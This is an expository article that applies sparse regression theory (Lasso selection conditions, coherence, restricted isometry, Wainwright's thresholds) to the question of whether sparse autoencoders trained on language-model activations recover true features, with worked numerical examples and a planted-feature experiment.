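# What sparse regression theory says about whether sparse autoencoders recover true features

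## Sparse autoencoders and what it would mean to recover true features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers interpret these directions as the concepts that the larger network uses. That interpretation depends on whether the procedure finds the hidden directions if the activity really is a sum of a few of them. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, sparse regression, since the 1990s. Their theorems give conditions under which a penalised regression selects the right variables, and show how it can otherwise shrink their coefficients, miss them or select others instead.

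### Activation vectors and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation vector x for every token, which is a list of n numbers, where n is often in the thousands. An image model computes the same kind of list for each patch of an image. Activation vectors hold rich information about a model's computations, but people can't interpret the raw numbers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out.

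The obvious approach is to read one coordinate at a time. Researchers call the coordinates neurons when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Some neurons match a recognisable concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives curve detectors in image models as an example, but adds that such clean neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

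A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the directions that represent concepts don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the directions are perpendicular and anyone who knew them could separate the concepts perfectly. Interpreting this layer therefore requires finding those directions rather than examining each neuron separately.

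The linear representation hypothesis generalises the example. It holds that each feature j of the input has a direction dⱼ in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where aⱼ is the strength of feature j on that token. A feature may be a very complicated function of the text. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute outright.

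Some direct evidence supports it. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was similar to the vector for a picture containing both. Over ten further examples, the similarity exceeded a calibrated baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while the same test on raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). This is evidence that the vectors for a few objects add up, but it is far from showing that every activation vector is a sum of a few features and little else, which sparse regression requires. Klindt and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for linearity in networks trained to classify, but it assumes that the map from the underlying variables to the data is invertible and that training reached the global optimum.

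Recovery theorems assume the hypothesis that x is a sparse sum of fixed directions, so they cannot be evidence for it. The existence of a trained SAE does not show that the hypothesis is true either, because the training procedure returns a full set of directions for any collection of vectors, including vectors with no sparse structure.

### Superposition

In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature also produces a little activity along the directions of others, which is called interference. If only a few features are active on any one token, the interference stays small, and a nonlinear function can remove much of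 it.

Three features in a plane show the effect. Their directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and are 120° apart. To read a feature, we project x onto its direction and apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and x is the zero vector, just as it would be for a token with no active features. The scheme therefore works when features are sparse but fails as they become dense.

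Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs with 20 features, each zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the 20 values into five dimensions and reconstructed them through a ReLU, with a training loss that weighted errors on some features more heavily than others. When the features were always active, the network stored only the five with the highest weights. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of them in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would generalise from these toy models to real networks.

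Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons in the image model InceptionV1, and attributes them to faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentage depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. If the hypothesis is right, the neurons in many layers are already a usable list of features, and a learned list would add less. The hypothesis would not cover vectors such as word embeddings, whose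 coordinates have no special status, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with them.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE takes superposition at its word and looks for more directions than there are coordinates. It has m hidden units, or latents, with m usually several times n. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of m non-negative numbers, the code:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

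Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and b is a list of m offsets. A latent fires when its row of W, multiplied into x, gives a number large enough to outweigh its offset. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as Dz, where the dictionary D has n rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, the direction that its latent contributes to the reconstruction. (Working SAEs usually add a constant vector to Dz as well, which changes nothing in the argument.) Training adjusts W, b and D together, over many millions of tokens, to lower the average of

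‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. It pushes small values to exactly zero, so a typical token has few active latents. A larger λ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. The atoms must have length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without making the code sparser. Doubling every atom and halving every entry of the code would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged, and this could be repeated indefinitely.

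Two common variants control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values on each input, setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers find a worrying transcript, look up which latents are active in it, and reuse those latents as probes on other transcripts or as parts of a causal diagram. In its September 2026 analysis of cybersecurity incidents, however, Anthropic worked mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning. When it examined activations, it mainly used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation vector into a paragraph of text, and the template lens, which scores how closely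 an activation vector resembles the average one that precedes a given word. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models into interpretable components, towards work that would benefit safety sooner.

### One token as a regression problem

In textbook regression, a statistician looks for the coefficients that best combine several columns of predictors into a column of observations. The SAE's task has the same form for a single token when the dictionary D is fixed.

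| Regression | Sparse autoencoder, one token |
|---|---|
| Observations | The n coordinates of x |
| Predictors | The m atoms, the columns of D |
| Coefficients | The m entries of the code z |
| Noise | Whatever part of x the true features leave unexplained |

With more predictors than observations, ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The same is true of the three directions in the plane. Because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the codes (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1), and in general (1 + t, t, t) for any t all reconstruct x = d₁ exactly. Among the non-negative codes, the L1 norm is 1 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so the L1 penalty selects the sparse code.

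The Lasso, the standard method of sparse regression, chooses coefficients that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. For a fixed D, its objective is the SAE's loss, but the textbook Lasso allows negative coefficients, which ReLU rules out. For example, when the first two features are both active with strength 1, x = d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. If negative coefficients are allowed, the code (0, 0, −1) has an L1 norm of 1, while the true code (1, 1, 0) has a norm of 2, so the Lasso would report one wrong feature in place of two right ones. Among non-negative codes that reproduce x exactly, the true one has the smallest L1 norm. In higher dimensions the outcome depends on the angles between the atoms, which conditions such as irrepresentability and restricted isometry express.

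Each token an SAE researcher collects adds a new regression, with its own n observations and m unknown coefficients, rather than more observations for an existing regression. More tokens therefore don't make the original token's code easier to determine, but they do help determine the dictionary D, because all tokens share it. Each new token supplies n numbers and, if k atoms are active on it, adds only k unknown strengths and the question of which k atoms they belong to. When k is well below n, the leftover information from many tokens can determine the n × m entries of D.

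A network's activation vector has no measurement error, so the noise in this regression is structure that the assumed features do not capture. That structure may well correlate with the features, whereas statisticians often model noise as random and independent of the predictors.

Three other differences from textbook regression matter more for which theorems apply. The first is that in regression the predictors are given, whereas an SAE has to learn D from the same data it is used to explain. This problem is called dictionary learning, or sparse coding, and results on the Lasso with known predictors do not automatically carry over to it.

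The SAE also only approximates the solution to the regression. A Lasso solver works on each x separately and improves the code step by step until the objective stops falling. An SAE's encoder computes the code with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, using the same W and b for every token. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

Finally, many theorems about learned dictionaries assume that the active features on each input are drawn at random, with little or no dependence between them. But concepts in language are correlated and nested. "Paris" tends to appear near "France", and every mention of a poodle is a mention of a dog. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by learning atoms that merge or split these concepts, even with unlimited data.

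### Three targets of recovery

Suppose each activation vector is x = D\*z\* plus noise, where the columns of D\* are the true features and z\* is a sparse, non-negative code. "Recovering the features" can then mean three things.

Support recovery means that z is non-zero exactly where z\* is, so the SAE activates the right atoms. Code recovery also requires z to be close to z\* in value. Dictionary recovery means that each direction (column) in D matches one in D\*. The order of the columns is arbitrary, and their scale and sign generally are too, but giving atoms length 1 fixes the scale and making codes non-negative fixes the sign.

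Recovering one target does not guarantee recovering the others. A code can have the right support but have every strength too low. It can also be numerically close to the true code but have the wrong support because dozens of wrong latents fire faintly. Even with a perfect dictionary, a poor encoder can choose the wrong atoms. Low reconstruction error guarantees none of the three, since different codes, such as (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), can reconstruct the same vector. Which failure matters depends on the use. An alarm that sounds whenever a certain latent fires requires the right support, comparing how strongly two prompts evoke a concept requires the right code, and changing a model's behaviour by adding an atom to its activations requires the right dictionary.

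In a real network, nobody knows D\* or z\*. Experimenters can plant features in synthetic data and check whether they are recovered. For real activations, Klindt and colleagues recommend measures of interpretability as a proxy. One is the word intrusion task, in which people look at words that score highly on one coordinate and try to spot an added word that does not belong. In a 2015 experiment that Klindt and colleagues cite, people succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary word embeddings and 71% with sparse versions of them, so the sparse coordinates were easier to understand. But a direction that mixes two related features can also be easy to understand, so the test does not show that the network used those coordinates.

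Agreement between training runs is another substitute for comparison with the true dictionary, D\*. If researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points and get two different dictionaries, at most one of them can be D\*. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run may make the same mistake. Two features that always fire together in a fixed ratio look, in the data, exactly like a single feature along their sum, so every run may learn that sum instead of the two features. Disagreement has two possible causes. The data may allow several dictionaries, in which case the true one is not identifiable and no training method can reliably find it. Or the data may allow only one, but training stops at different imperfect solutions. A better optimiser would fix only the second problem.

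## One activation with known feature directions: when the L1 penalty selects the right ones

In the easiest version of the recovery problem, D is already the true dictionary and x = Dz\* with no noise. A solver finds the exact minimum of the loss for this one activation vector, so no encoder has to approximate it. The L1 penalty is then the only possible source of error. If it activates the wrong atoms, more tokens or a better encoder won't correct the mistake.

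The true code is usually the sparsest one that reconstructs the activation. Two different codes with k active atoms each can reconstruct the same vector only if some set of 2k atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Atoms that point in random directions in 768 dimensions become dependent only once there are 769 of them, so a code with up to 384 active atoms is sparser than any other code for the same vector. Finding it by brute force would mean trying every set of k atoms. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, notes that the problem is NP-hard for unrestricted dictionaries, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. The L1 penalty replaces the search with a problem that computers can solve quickly, but the solution is not always the sparsest code.

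### Deriving the irrepresentable condition

Let r = x − Dz be the residual, the part of x that the code z fails to reconstruct, and let dⱼᵀr be its dot product with atom j. Raising zⱼ from zero by a tiny amount t lowers the squared error by about 2t·dⱼᵀr and raises the penalty by λt, so it lowers the objective only if dⱼᵀr exceeds λ/2. At the minimum, no change lowers the objective, so every inactive atom has |dⱼᵀr| ≤ λ/2, and every active atom has dⱼᵀr equal to λ/2 times the sign of its coefficient.

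To find out whether the right support can meet these requirements, assume that it does. Let A be the matrix of the k active atoms, s the list of their signs, and u\* and u their true and estimated strengths. The residual is then A(u\* − u), and the requirement for active atoms becomes AᵀA(u\* − u) = (λ/2)s. Solving it gives

u = u\* − (λ/2)(AᵀA)⁻¹s  and  r = (λ/2)A(AᵀA)⁻¹s.

Putting this residual into the requirement for inactive atoms cancels λ/2 from both sides and leaves

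|dⱼᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹s| ≤ 1 for every inactive atom j.

With "less than" in place of "at most", this is the irrepresentable condition, which Zhao and Yu (2006) named in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. If we regress an inactive atom dⱼ on the active atoms, the coefficients are (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀdⱼ. When each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of its feature, the sum must be less than 1 in absolute value. The condition is called "irrepresentable" because it fails when the active atoms represent an inactive one too well.

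The true features must also be strong enough that the subtraction in the formula for u doesn't eliminate them. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) separates the irrepresentable condition, which excludes false atoms, from the minimum strength needed to select true ones. Lowering λ relaxes the strength requirement but doesn't affect the irrepresentable condition, because λ cancels out of it.

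Zhao and Yu proved their theorem for regressions in which the number of observations grows without limit. If the condition holds with some margin, a suitable choice of λ selects the right variables with probability approaching 1. If it fails, that probability does not approach 1, even when the best λ is picked for each dataset with hindsight. This limit doesn't arise in an SAE, because a token always supplies exactly n observations. But the algebra above holds for any n, and Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (2006) gives the exact version for a fixed number of observations with noise included.

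An SAE's codes are non-negative, which makes the condition easier to meet. All the signs in s are then +1, and an inactive atom can only enter with a positive coefficient, so only large positive values do harm:

dⱼᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹s < 1, with s a list of ones.

For the three directions 120° apart in the previous section, the value for the third is −2 when the first two are active. The ordinary Lasso therefore fails, as it did there, while the non-negative Lasso selects the right pair.

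### An atom between two active ones

Suppose a token in a text about Lyon activates two features, "France" and "city", each with strength 1, and their atoms d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular. A third atom d₃, for "Paris", is inactive but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to each of the other two. Because d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, AᵀA is the identity matrix and the value for d₃ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. This exceeds 1, so the condition fails and no λ gives the right support.

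| λ | France | city | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

For every λ below 1.4, the Lasso selects both true atoms and the false one, "Paris". From 1.4 up to 2.4 it selects only "Paris", and beyond that it selects nothing.

At λ = 0.2, for example, if the Lasso used only the two true atoms, it would shrink each strength from 1 to 0.9 and leave a residual of 0.1d₁ + 0.1d₂. The dot product of d₃ with this residual is 0.12, which is more than λ/2 = 0.1, so activating "Paris" reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The total loss falls from 0.3800 to 0.3786. Zhao and Yu give the same explanation for regression in general, that the penalty shrinks the true coefficients too much and a correlated false variable enters to make up the difference.

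If d₃ had a cosine of 0.6 to one active atom and −0.6 to the other, the two contributions would cancel, giving a value of 0. The Lasso would then select the right pair for any λ below 2. The same cancellation happens in ordinary regression when the two true coefficients have opposite signs. Zhao and Yu simulated such a case with 1,000 observations, two independent predictors, and a third predictor equal to two thirds of each plus noise. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the value is 4/3, and the Lasso selected the false predictor first and never dropped it. When the coefficients were changed to −2 and 3, the value became 0, and the Lasso excluded the false predictor at a moderate λ.

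Selection errors come from an inactive atom that lies between active atoms that are far apart, not from similarity between atoms in itself. If d₁ and d₂ also had a cosine of 0.6 to each other, the value for d₃ would fall from 1.2 to 0.75 and the Lasso would select correctly. Zhao and Yu prove this more generally for predictors that all share one positive correlation below 1, provided that the number of relevant predictors stays fixed.

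How close the value is to 1 also predicts how often selection succeeds when the data are noisy. In another simulation, Zhao and Yu drew 100 random designs with 100 observations and 32 predictors, five of them relevant. For each design, they generated 1,000 noisy datasets and checked whether any λ gave the right signs. A working λ existed for nearly every dataset when the largest value among the irrelevant predictors was below about 0.8, and for hardly any when it was above about 1.3.

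### What coherence guarantees

Checking the irrepresentable condition requires knowing which atoms are active, which is what the regression is used to find. Theorists have therefore looked for conditions that depend only on the dictionary and apply to every set of active atoms of a given size.

Tropp's exact recovery condition removes the dependence on signs. It requires the absolute values of the coefficients of dⱼ on the active atoms to add up to less than 1 for every inactive j, which is equivalent to the irrepresentable condition holding for every sign pattern. When it holds, the true code is the unique sparsest one, and both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find it. Basis pursuit picks the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce x exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly adds the atom with the largest dot product with the current residual and refits.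 In the Lyon example the condition fails, and orthogonal matching pursuit would start with "Paris", whose dot product with x is 1.2, compared with 1 for each true atom. Basis pursuit would still succeed, because the three atoms are linearly independent and only one code reproduces x. However, basis pursuit corresponds to letting λ shrink to zero, and an SAE trains with a positive λ.

The condition still depends on which atoms are active. Coherence, written μ, removes that dependence as well. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. An inactive atom has a cosine of at most μ with each of the k active ones, which contributes at most kμ to the value. The overlap among the active atoms can inflate this by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (k − 1)μ). The value is therefore below 1 whenever kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which rearranges to

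k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

This is Tropp's guarantee for basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit, and Zhao and Yu derive the same bound for the Lasso. They also show that the bound is tight by constructing atoms that reach it and break the condition. Their construction gives negative values, which would not matter to an SAE, but reversing the imitating atom's direction produces a failure for non-negative codes too.

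Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when there are more atoms than dimensions. For m atoms in n dimensions the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

Suppose a small SAE has n = 768 dimensions, m = 4,096 atoms and k = 40 active atoms on each token. The Welch bound gives μ ≥ 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms, even with the best possible arrangement of atoms. Covering 40 would take nearly 2,500 dimensions with the same number of atoms. If the atoms are random, the most similar of the 8.4 million pairs has a cosine of about 0.19, and the guarantee covers only three active atoms.

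Tropp calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because a single pair of similar atoms determines it. A dictionary with thousands of well-separated atoms and one pair of near-duplicates has a coherence close to 1. Tropp's refinement, cumulative coherence, adds up the largest absolute cosines between one atom and several others. His condition is that the total for k other atoms plus the total for k − 1 other atoms is less than 1. This helps when most atoms are almost perpendicular and only a few are close. It hardly helps with random atoms, whose similarities are spread evenly. The 40 largest absolute cosines between one random atom and the rest already add up to about 4.

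### What restricted isometry guarantees

The restricted isometry property (RIP) considers sets of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at order q with constant δ if every code v with at most q non-zero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖².

Multiplying a sparse code by D then changes its squared length by at most a fraction δ. Equivalently, for every set of q atoms, the eigenvalues of the matrix of their dot products lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. If the atoms were perpendicular, the eigenvalues would all be 1. Order 2k matters most because the difference between two codes with k active atoms has up to 2k non-zero entries. If δ at that order is below 1, two different codes of this kind cannot give the same activation vector.

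Recovery by an L1 method requires a smaller δ. In *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, Cai and Zhang (2013) list several successively weaker requirements at order 2k, including δ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, and prove that δ < √(1/2) ≈ 0.707 is enough for basis pursuit to recover every code with k active atoms exactly. They also show that this threshold can't be raised, because for any higher threshold and large enough k, some dictionary meets it but basis pursuit fails to recover some sparse code. At order k, the corresponding sharp threshold is 1/3.

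Their theorem covers noise and codes that are only approximately sparse. If the noise has length at most ε, and the solver picks the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce x to within ε, then the error in the code is at most a constant times ε. The constant is about 12 for δ = 0.5 at order 2k. Entries beyond the k largest add to this bound in proportion to their total absolute value divided by √k. This result suits activation vectors better than exact recovery, since a real token may have many weakly active features.

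These guarantees apply to the values in the code but not to its support. Suppose 40 perpendicular atoms are active, each with strength 1, and one inactive atom has a cosine of 0.03 to each of them. That is less than the typical cosine between random atoms in 768 dimensions, which is about 0.036. But the inactive atom's cosines with the active atoms add up to 40 × 0.03 = 1.2, so the Lasso activates it at every λ that keeps the true atoms. The RIP constant δ is still only 0.19, which meets every threshold above, because the eigenvalues for any set of these 41 atoms lie between 0.81 and 1.19. Gauraha and Parui use a smaller example of the same kind, with four perpendicular active atoms and a fifth that has a cosine of ½ to each.

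The discrepancy arises because the two quantities add up many small similarities differently. If an atom has a cosine of c to each of k perpendicular active atoms, the irrepresentable condition depends on kc, whereas RIP depends on √k·c. A small enough RIP constant does imply correct selection, but it has to shrink as k grows. At order k + 1, a constant below 1/(1 + √k) is sufficient. For k = 40, that threshold is about 0.14.

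Random atoms do not come close to that. For a typical set of 80 atoms in 768 dimensions (order 2k for the small SAE), the eigenvalues run from about (1 − √(80/768))² = 0.46 to (1 + √(80/768))² = 1.75. So δ is at least 0.75, above even the sharp threshold of 0.707. Part of the excess comes from the atoms' scale. Multiplying them all by one common factor does not affect which codes basis pursuit recovers, and it could centre the range at 1, which would lower the figure for a typical set to 0.58. That is still above the older threshold of 0.414, though below the sharp one. But RIP has to hold for every set of 80 atoms, and the worst sets deviate further than the typical one. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets, too many to check individually.

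### A nearly correct code with the wrong support

In the example with 40 active atoms, the Lasso at λ = 0.2 gives each true atom a strength of about 0.90 and the false atom a strength of 0.02. In the Lyon example, it gives the two true atoms 0.86 each and the false atom 0.07. As λ falls, each code approaches the true one, but its support stays wrong.

In *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, Meinshausen and Yu (2009) confirmed that no sequence of λ values leads to correct selection when the irrepresentable condition fails. They also proved that the code can still converge to the truth under a weaker condition, which requires that no small set of predictors be too close to linearly dependent. If the relevant eigenvalues stay within fixed bounds, the squared error of the code is on the order of the noise variance times k ln(m)/n. Apart from the logarithm,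 this matches the error achievable when the true support is known. The number of selected variables is then on the order of k. They include every variable with a large true coefficient, and any falsely selected variables have small coefficients.

This suggests discarding every coefficient below some cut-off. Meinshausen and Yu prove that the thresholded Lasso selects the right variables under their weaker requirement, provided the true coefficients are large enough to exceed the false ones. In the Lyon example, any cut-off between 0.07 and 0.86 works at λ = 0.2, but none works at λ = 1, because "Paris" then has a larger coefficient than either true feature. A JumpReLU SAE applies this kind of cut-off, but to the output of a one-step encoder rather than the solution of a regression. A cut-off also cannot distinguish a false latent from a feature that is present but weak.

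*The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang and Huang, 2008) gives a related guarantee that allows many small non-zero coefficients. The guarantee requires the eigenvalues for every set of predictors up to a certain size to lie within fixed bounds. The Lasso then selects a number of variables proportional to the number of large coefficients, and misses only coefficients below a certain size. In general, neither the eigenvalue condition nor the irrepresentable condition implies the other.

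Neither theorem applies at the size of the small SAE. In the simplest case, Zhang and Huang's eigenvalue bounds have to hold for sets of more than (2 + 4C)k atoms, where C is the ratio of the highest permitted eigenvalue to the lowest. C is at least 1, so for k = 40 the sets must have at least 241 atoms. For a typical random set of that size, C is already about 12.6, which raises the requirement to roughly 2,100 atoms. Any set of more than 768 atoms is linearly dependent, so the condition cannot hold. Meinshausen and Yu's condition would involve sets of at least 324k = 12,960 atoms, although they expect that the constant behind this number could be improved. Both results describe how the Lasso fails as problems grow, and neither bounds the error on any one token of this SAE.

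### Random atoms and the average case

The guarantees so far must cover the worst possible support, in which all 40 active atoms correlate positively with the same inactive one. With random atoms, some correlations are positive and others negative, so most of their effect cancels. The coefficients of a random inactive atom on the 40 active ones have a typical size of 0.037. Their absolute values add up to about 1.2, so Tropp's condition fails for most inactive atoms, but their signed sum is usually within 0.24 of zero.

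Chance can still produce a bad case if there are enough inactive atoms. In *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) generated up to 10,000 independent random predictors with 50 observations and looked for the five that best reproduced one chosen predictor. They concluded that even a couple of unrelated predictors can approximate a variable well, and can replace it in the selected model when predictors greatly outnumber observations.

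Wainwright worked out exactly how large n has to be to avoid this. For random atoms, the value of an inactive atom varies around zero with a variance of about k/(n − k − 1). There are m − k inactive atoms, and the largest of that many independent normal variables lies about √(2 ln(m − k)) standard deviations above the mean. For this largest value to stay below 1 we need

n > 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1.

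Wainwright proved that this is a sharp threshold when the entries of the atoms are independent normal variables. As the problem grows, a suitable λ selects exactly the right atoms with probability approaching 1 if n is above the threshold by a fixed proportion, and no λ does so if n is below it by a fixed proportion. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 atoms and 200 trials per setting, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted threshold, and more steeply for larger problems.

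For the small SAE with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the threshold is 706, so n = 768 is large enough. With 16,384 atoms, the threshold is 817, and n = 768 is too small. (The leading term 2k ln(m − k) alone gives 665 and 776, with the same outcome.) At n = 768, the theorem allows up to 43 active atoms in the smaller dictionary and 37 in the larger one. The average-case theorem therefore narrowly covers the smaller SAE, for which the worst-case theorems guarantee nothing.

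At these sizes, recovery worsens gradually around the threshold. If we approximate the values of the inactive atoms by a normal distribution, a noiseless token has about a 4% chance of at least one false active atom with 4,096 atoms and about a 15% chance with 16,384. Even with the larger dictionary, most noiseless tokens would still have the right support.

Noise reduces the margin quickly. The residual then contains both the noise and the part that shrinkage leaves behind, and an inactive atom can enter by matching either. Raising λ excludes more false atoms but shrinks the true ones more. Suppose all 40 features have strength 1 and the unexplained part of x points in a random direction and makes up 10% of its squared length. Wainwright's formula for the spread of the inactive values then implies that λ must be about 1 for a 50% chance of selecting no false atom among the 4,096. At that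 λ, the Lasso removes about half the strength of every true feature. If the features vary in strength, it sets the weaker ones to zero.

Wainwright notes that when n grows in proportion to m, basis pursuit without noise can recover codes whose number of active atoms also grows in proportion to m, whereas the Lasso with noise can handle only on the order of m/ln m active atoms. In simulations, Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices equivalent to m random atoms in m dimensions, with an eighth of the atoms active, and checked the irrepresentable condition. It held in all of 1,000 draws for m = 8, in 43% for m = 128 and in 19.5% for m = 256. Selecting the right atoms is therefore harder with a larger dictionary, even if the same fraction of atoms is active, unless the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of active atoms.

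### What random atoms leave out

A dictionary of concepts is unlikely to look random, because related concepts may have similar directions. Related concepts also tend to occur together, so the atoms active on a token are not a random draw from the dictionary. For example, an atom for "Paris" can lead the L1 penalty to select the wrong atoms on exactly those tokens that activate both "France" and "city".

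Wainwright's theorem also covers correlated atoms, but its guarantee is weaker. It assumes that the irrepresentable condition, in Tropp's sign-free form, holds for the underlying correlations with a margin η, so that the absolute coefficients of any inactive atom add up to at most 1 − η. The number of dimensions needed to guarantee success then rises by a factor of at least 1/η². With η = 0.5, the small SAE would need about 2,700 dimensions for the guarantee instead of 706. Wainwright also gives a lower threshold, below which the Lasso fails, but the theorem does not cover the range between the two thresholds.

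Adding dimensions doesn't help if the underlying correlations break the condition. Suppose all 4,096 atoms are random except "Paris", which keeps its cosine of 0.6 to "France" and to "city". On a token where "France", "city" and 38 random features are active, the value for "Paris" is 1.2 plus a random contribution from the other 38, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The value exceeds 1 on roughly 95% of such tokens. More dimensions would shrink the random contribution and bring the value closer to 1.2, making the false activation more certain.

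## Planted features: when data determine an unknown dictionary

A real SAE has to learn its dictionary from the same activation vectors that it decomposes. To test whether it can, researchers plant features by choosing the true directions themselves and generating artificial activation vectors from them. They then compare the learned atoms with the planted directions.

### The 2022 interim report

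An early test of this kind is Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022. The team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and built each artificial vector from about five of them on average, at random strengths. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. The team then trained an SAE on about 15 million of these vectors, using a loss that had an L1 penalty but no term for matching the planted directions.

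To measure recovery, the team took each planted feature, found the learned atom with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaged these maxima over all planted features. This average is the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = average over i of maxⱼ cos(d\*ᵢ, dⱼ)

A perfect dictionary scores 1, whatever the order of its atoms, while 512 unrelated random atoms in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19.

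The SAE recovered the planted features almost completely across a nearly tenfold range of penalties. Recovery stayed high with up to eight times as many latents as features, although larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the vectors well but recovered the features poorly.

MMCS measures only whether each planted feature has a match. Learned atoms that match nothing don't affect the score, and neither do extra copies of the same feature. In a dictionary eight times too large, seven eighths of the atoms could be false without lowering the score, and in a real network nobody could tell them from the true ones.

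### A proof that assumes the dictionary

The result slightly surprised the team, since an SAE might have learned atoms that reconstruct well but aren't the true ones. For theoretical support, they cited a proof of recovery by L1 minimisation in the textbook *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models* (Wright and Ma, 2020). The basic theorem in the cited chapter assumes that y = Ax, where the columns of A have length 1 and coherence μ. If x has at most 1/(2μ) non-zero entries, it is the unique code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces y.

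The theorem takes the dictionary A as given. Like Tropp's, it is a result about code recovery, so it does not explain why the SAE found the right atoms. It would not cover the codes in this experiment either. The coherence of 512 random atoms in 256 dimensions is about 0.28, so the theorem guarantees recovery only when one atom is active, or up to two in its sharpest version. Wainwright's average-case threshold is much more favourable, requiring only 68 dimensions for five active atoms out of 512. Someone who already knew the dictionary could therefore expect the L1 penalty to select the right atoms on most vectors.

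When the dictionary D is fixed, the loss is a convex function of the code, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. Learning D as well makes the problem harder because the loss is no longer convex. Swapping two atoms, along with their entries in every code, gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions has two identical atoms halfway between the originals and is usually worse. Theory therefore has to establish both that the true dictionary is the only one that fits the data and that training can find it.

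### Spark and unique codes

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Two different codes with k active atoms each can give the same activation vector only if some set of 2k atoms is linearly dependent. If the spark is above 2k, no such set exists, so each activation vector has at most one code with k active atoms.

The three directions 120° apart in a plane have a spark of 3, so codes with one active atom are unique, but codes with two need not be.

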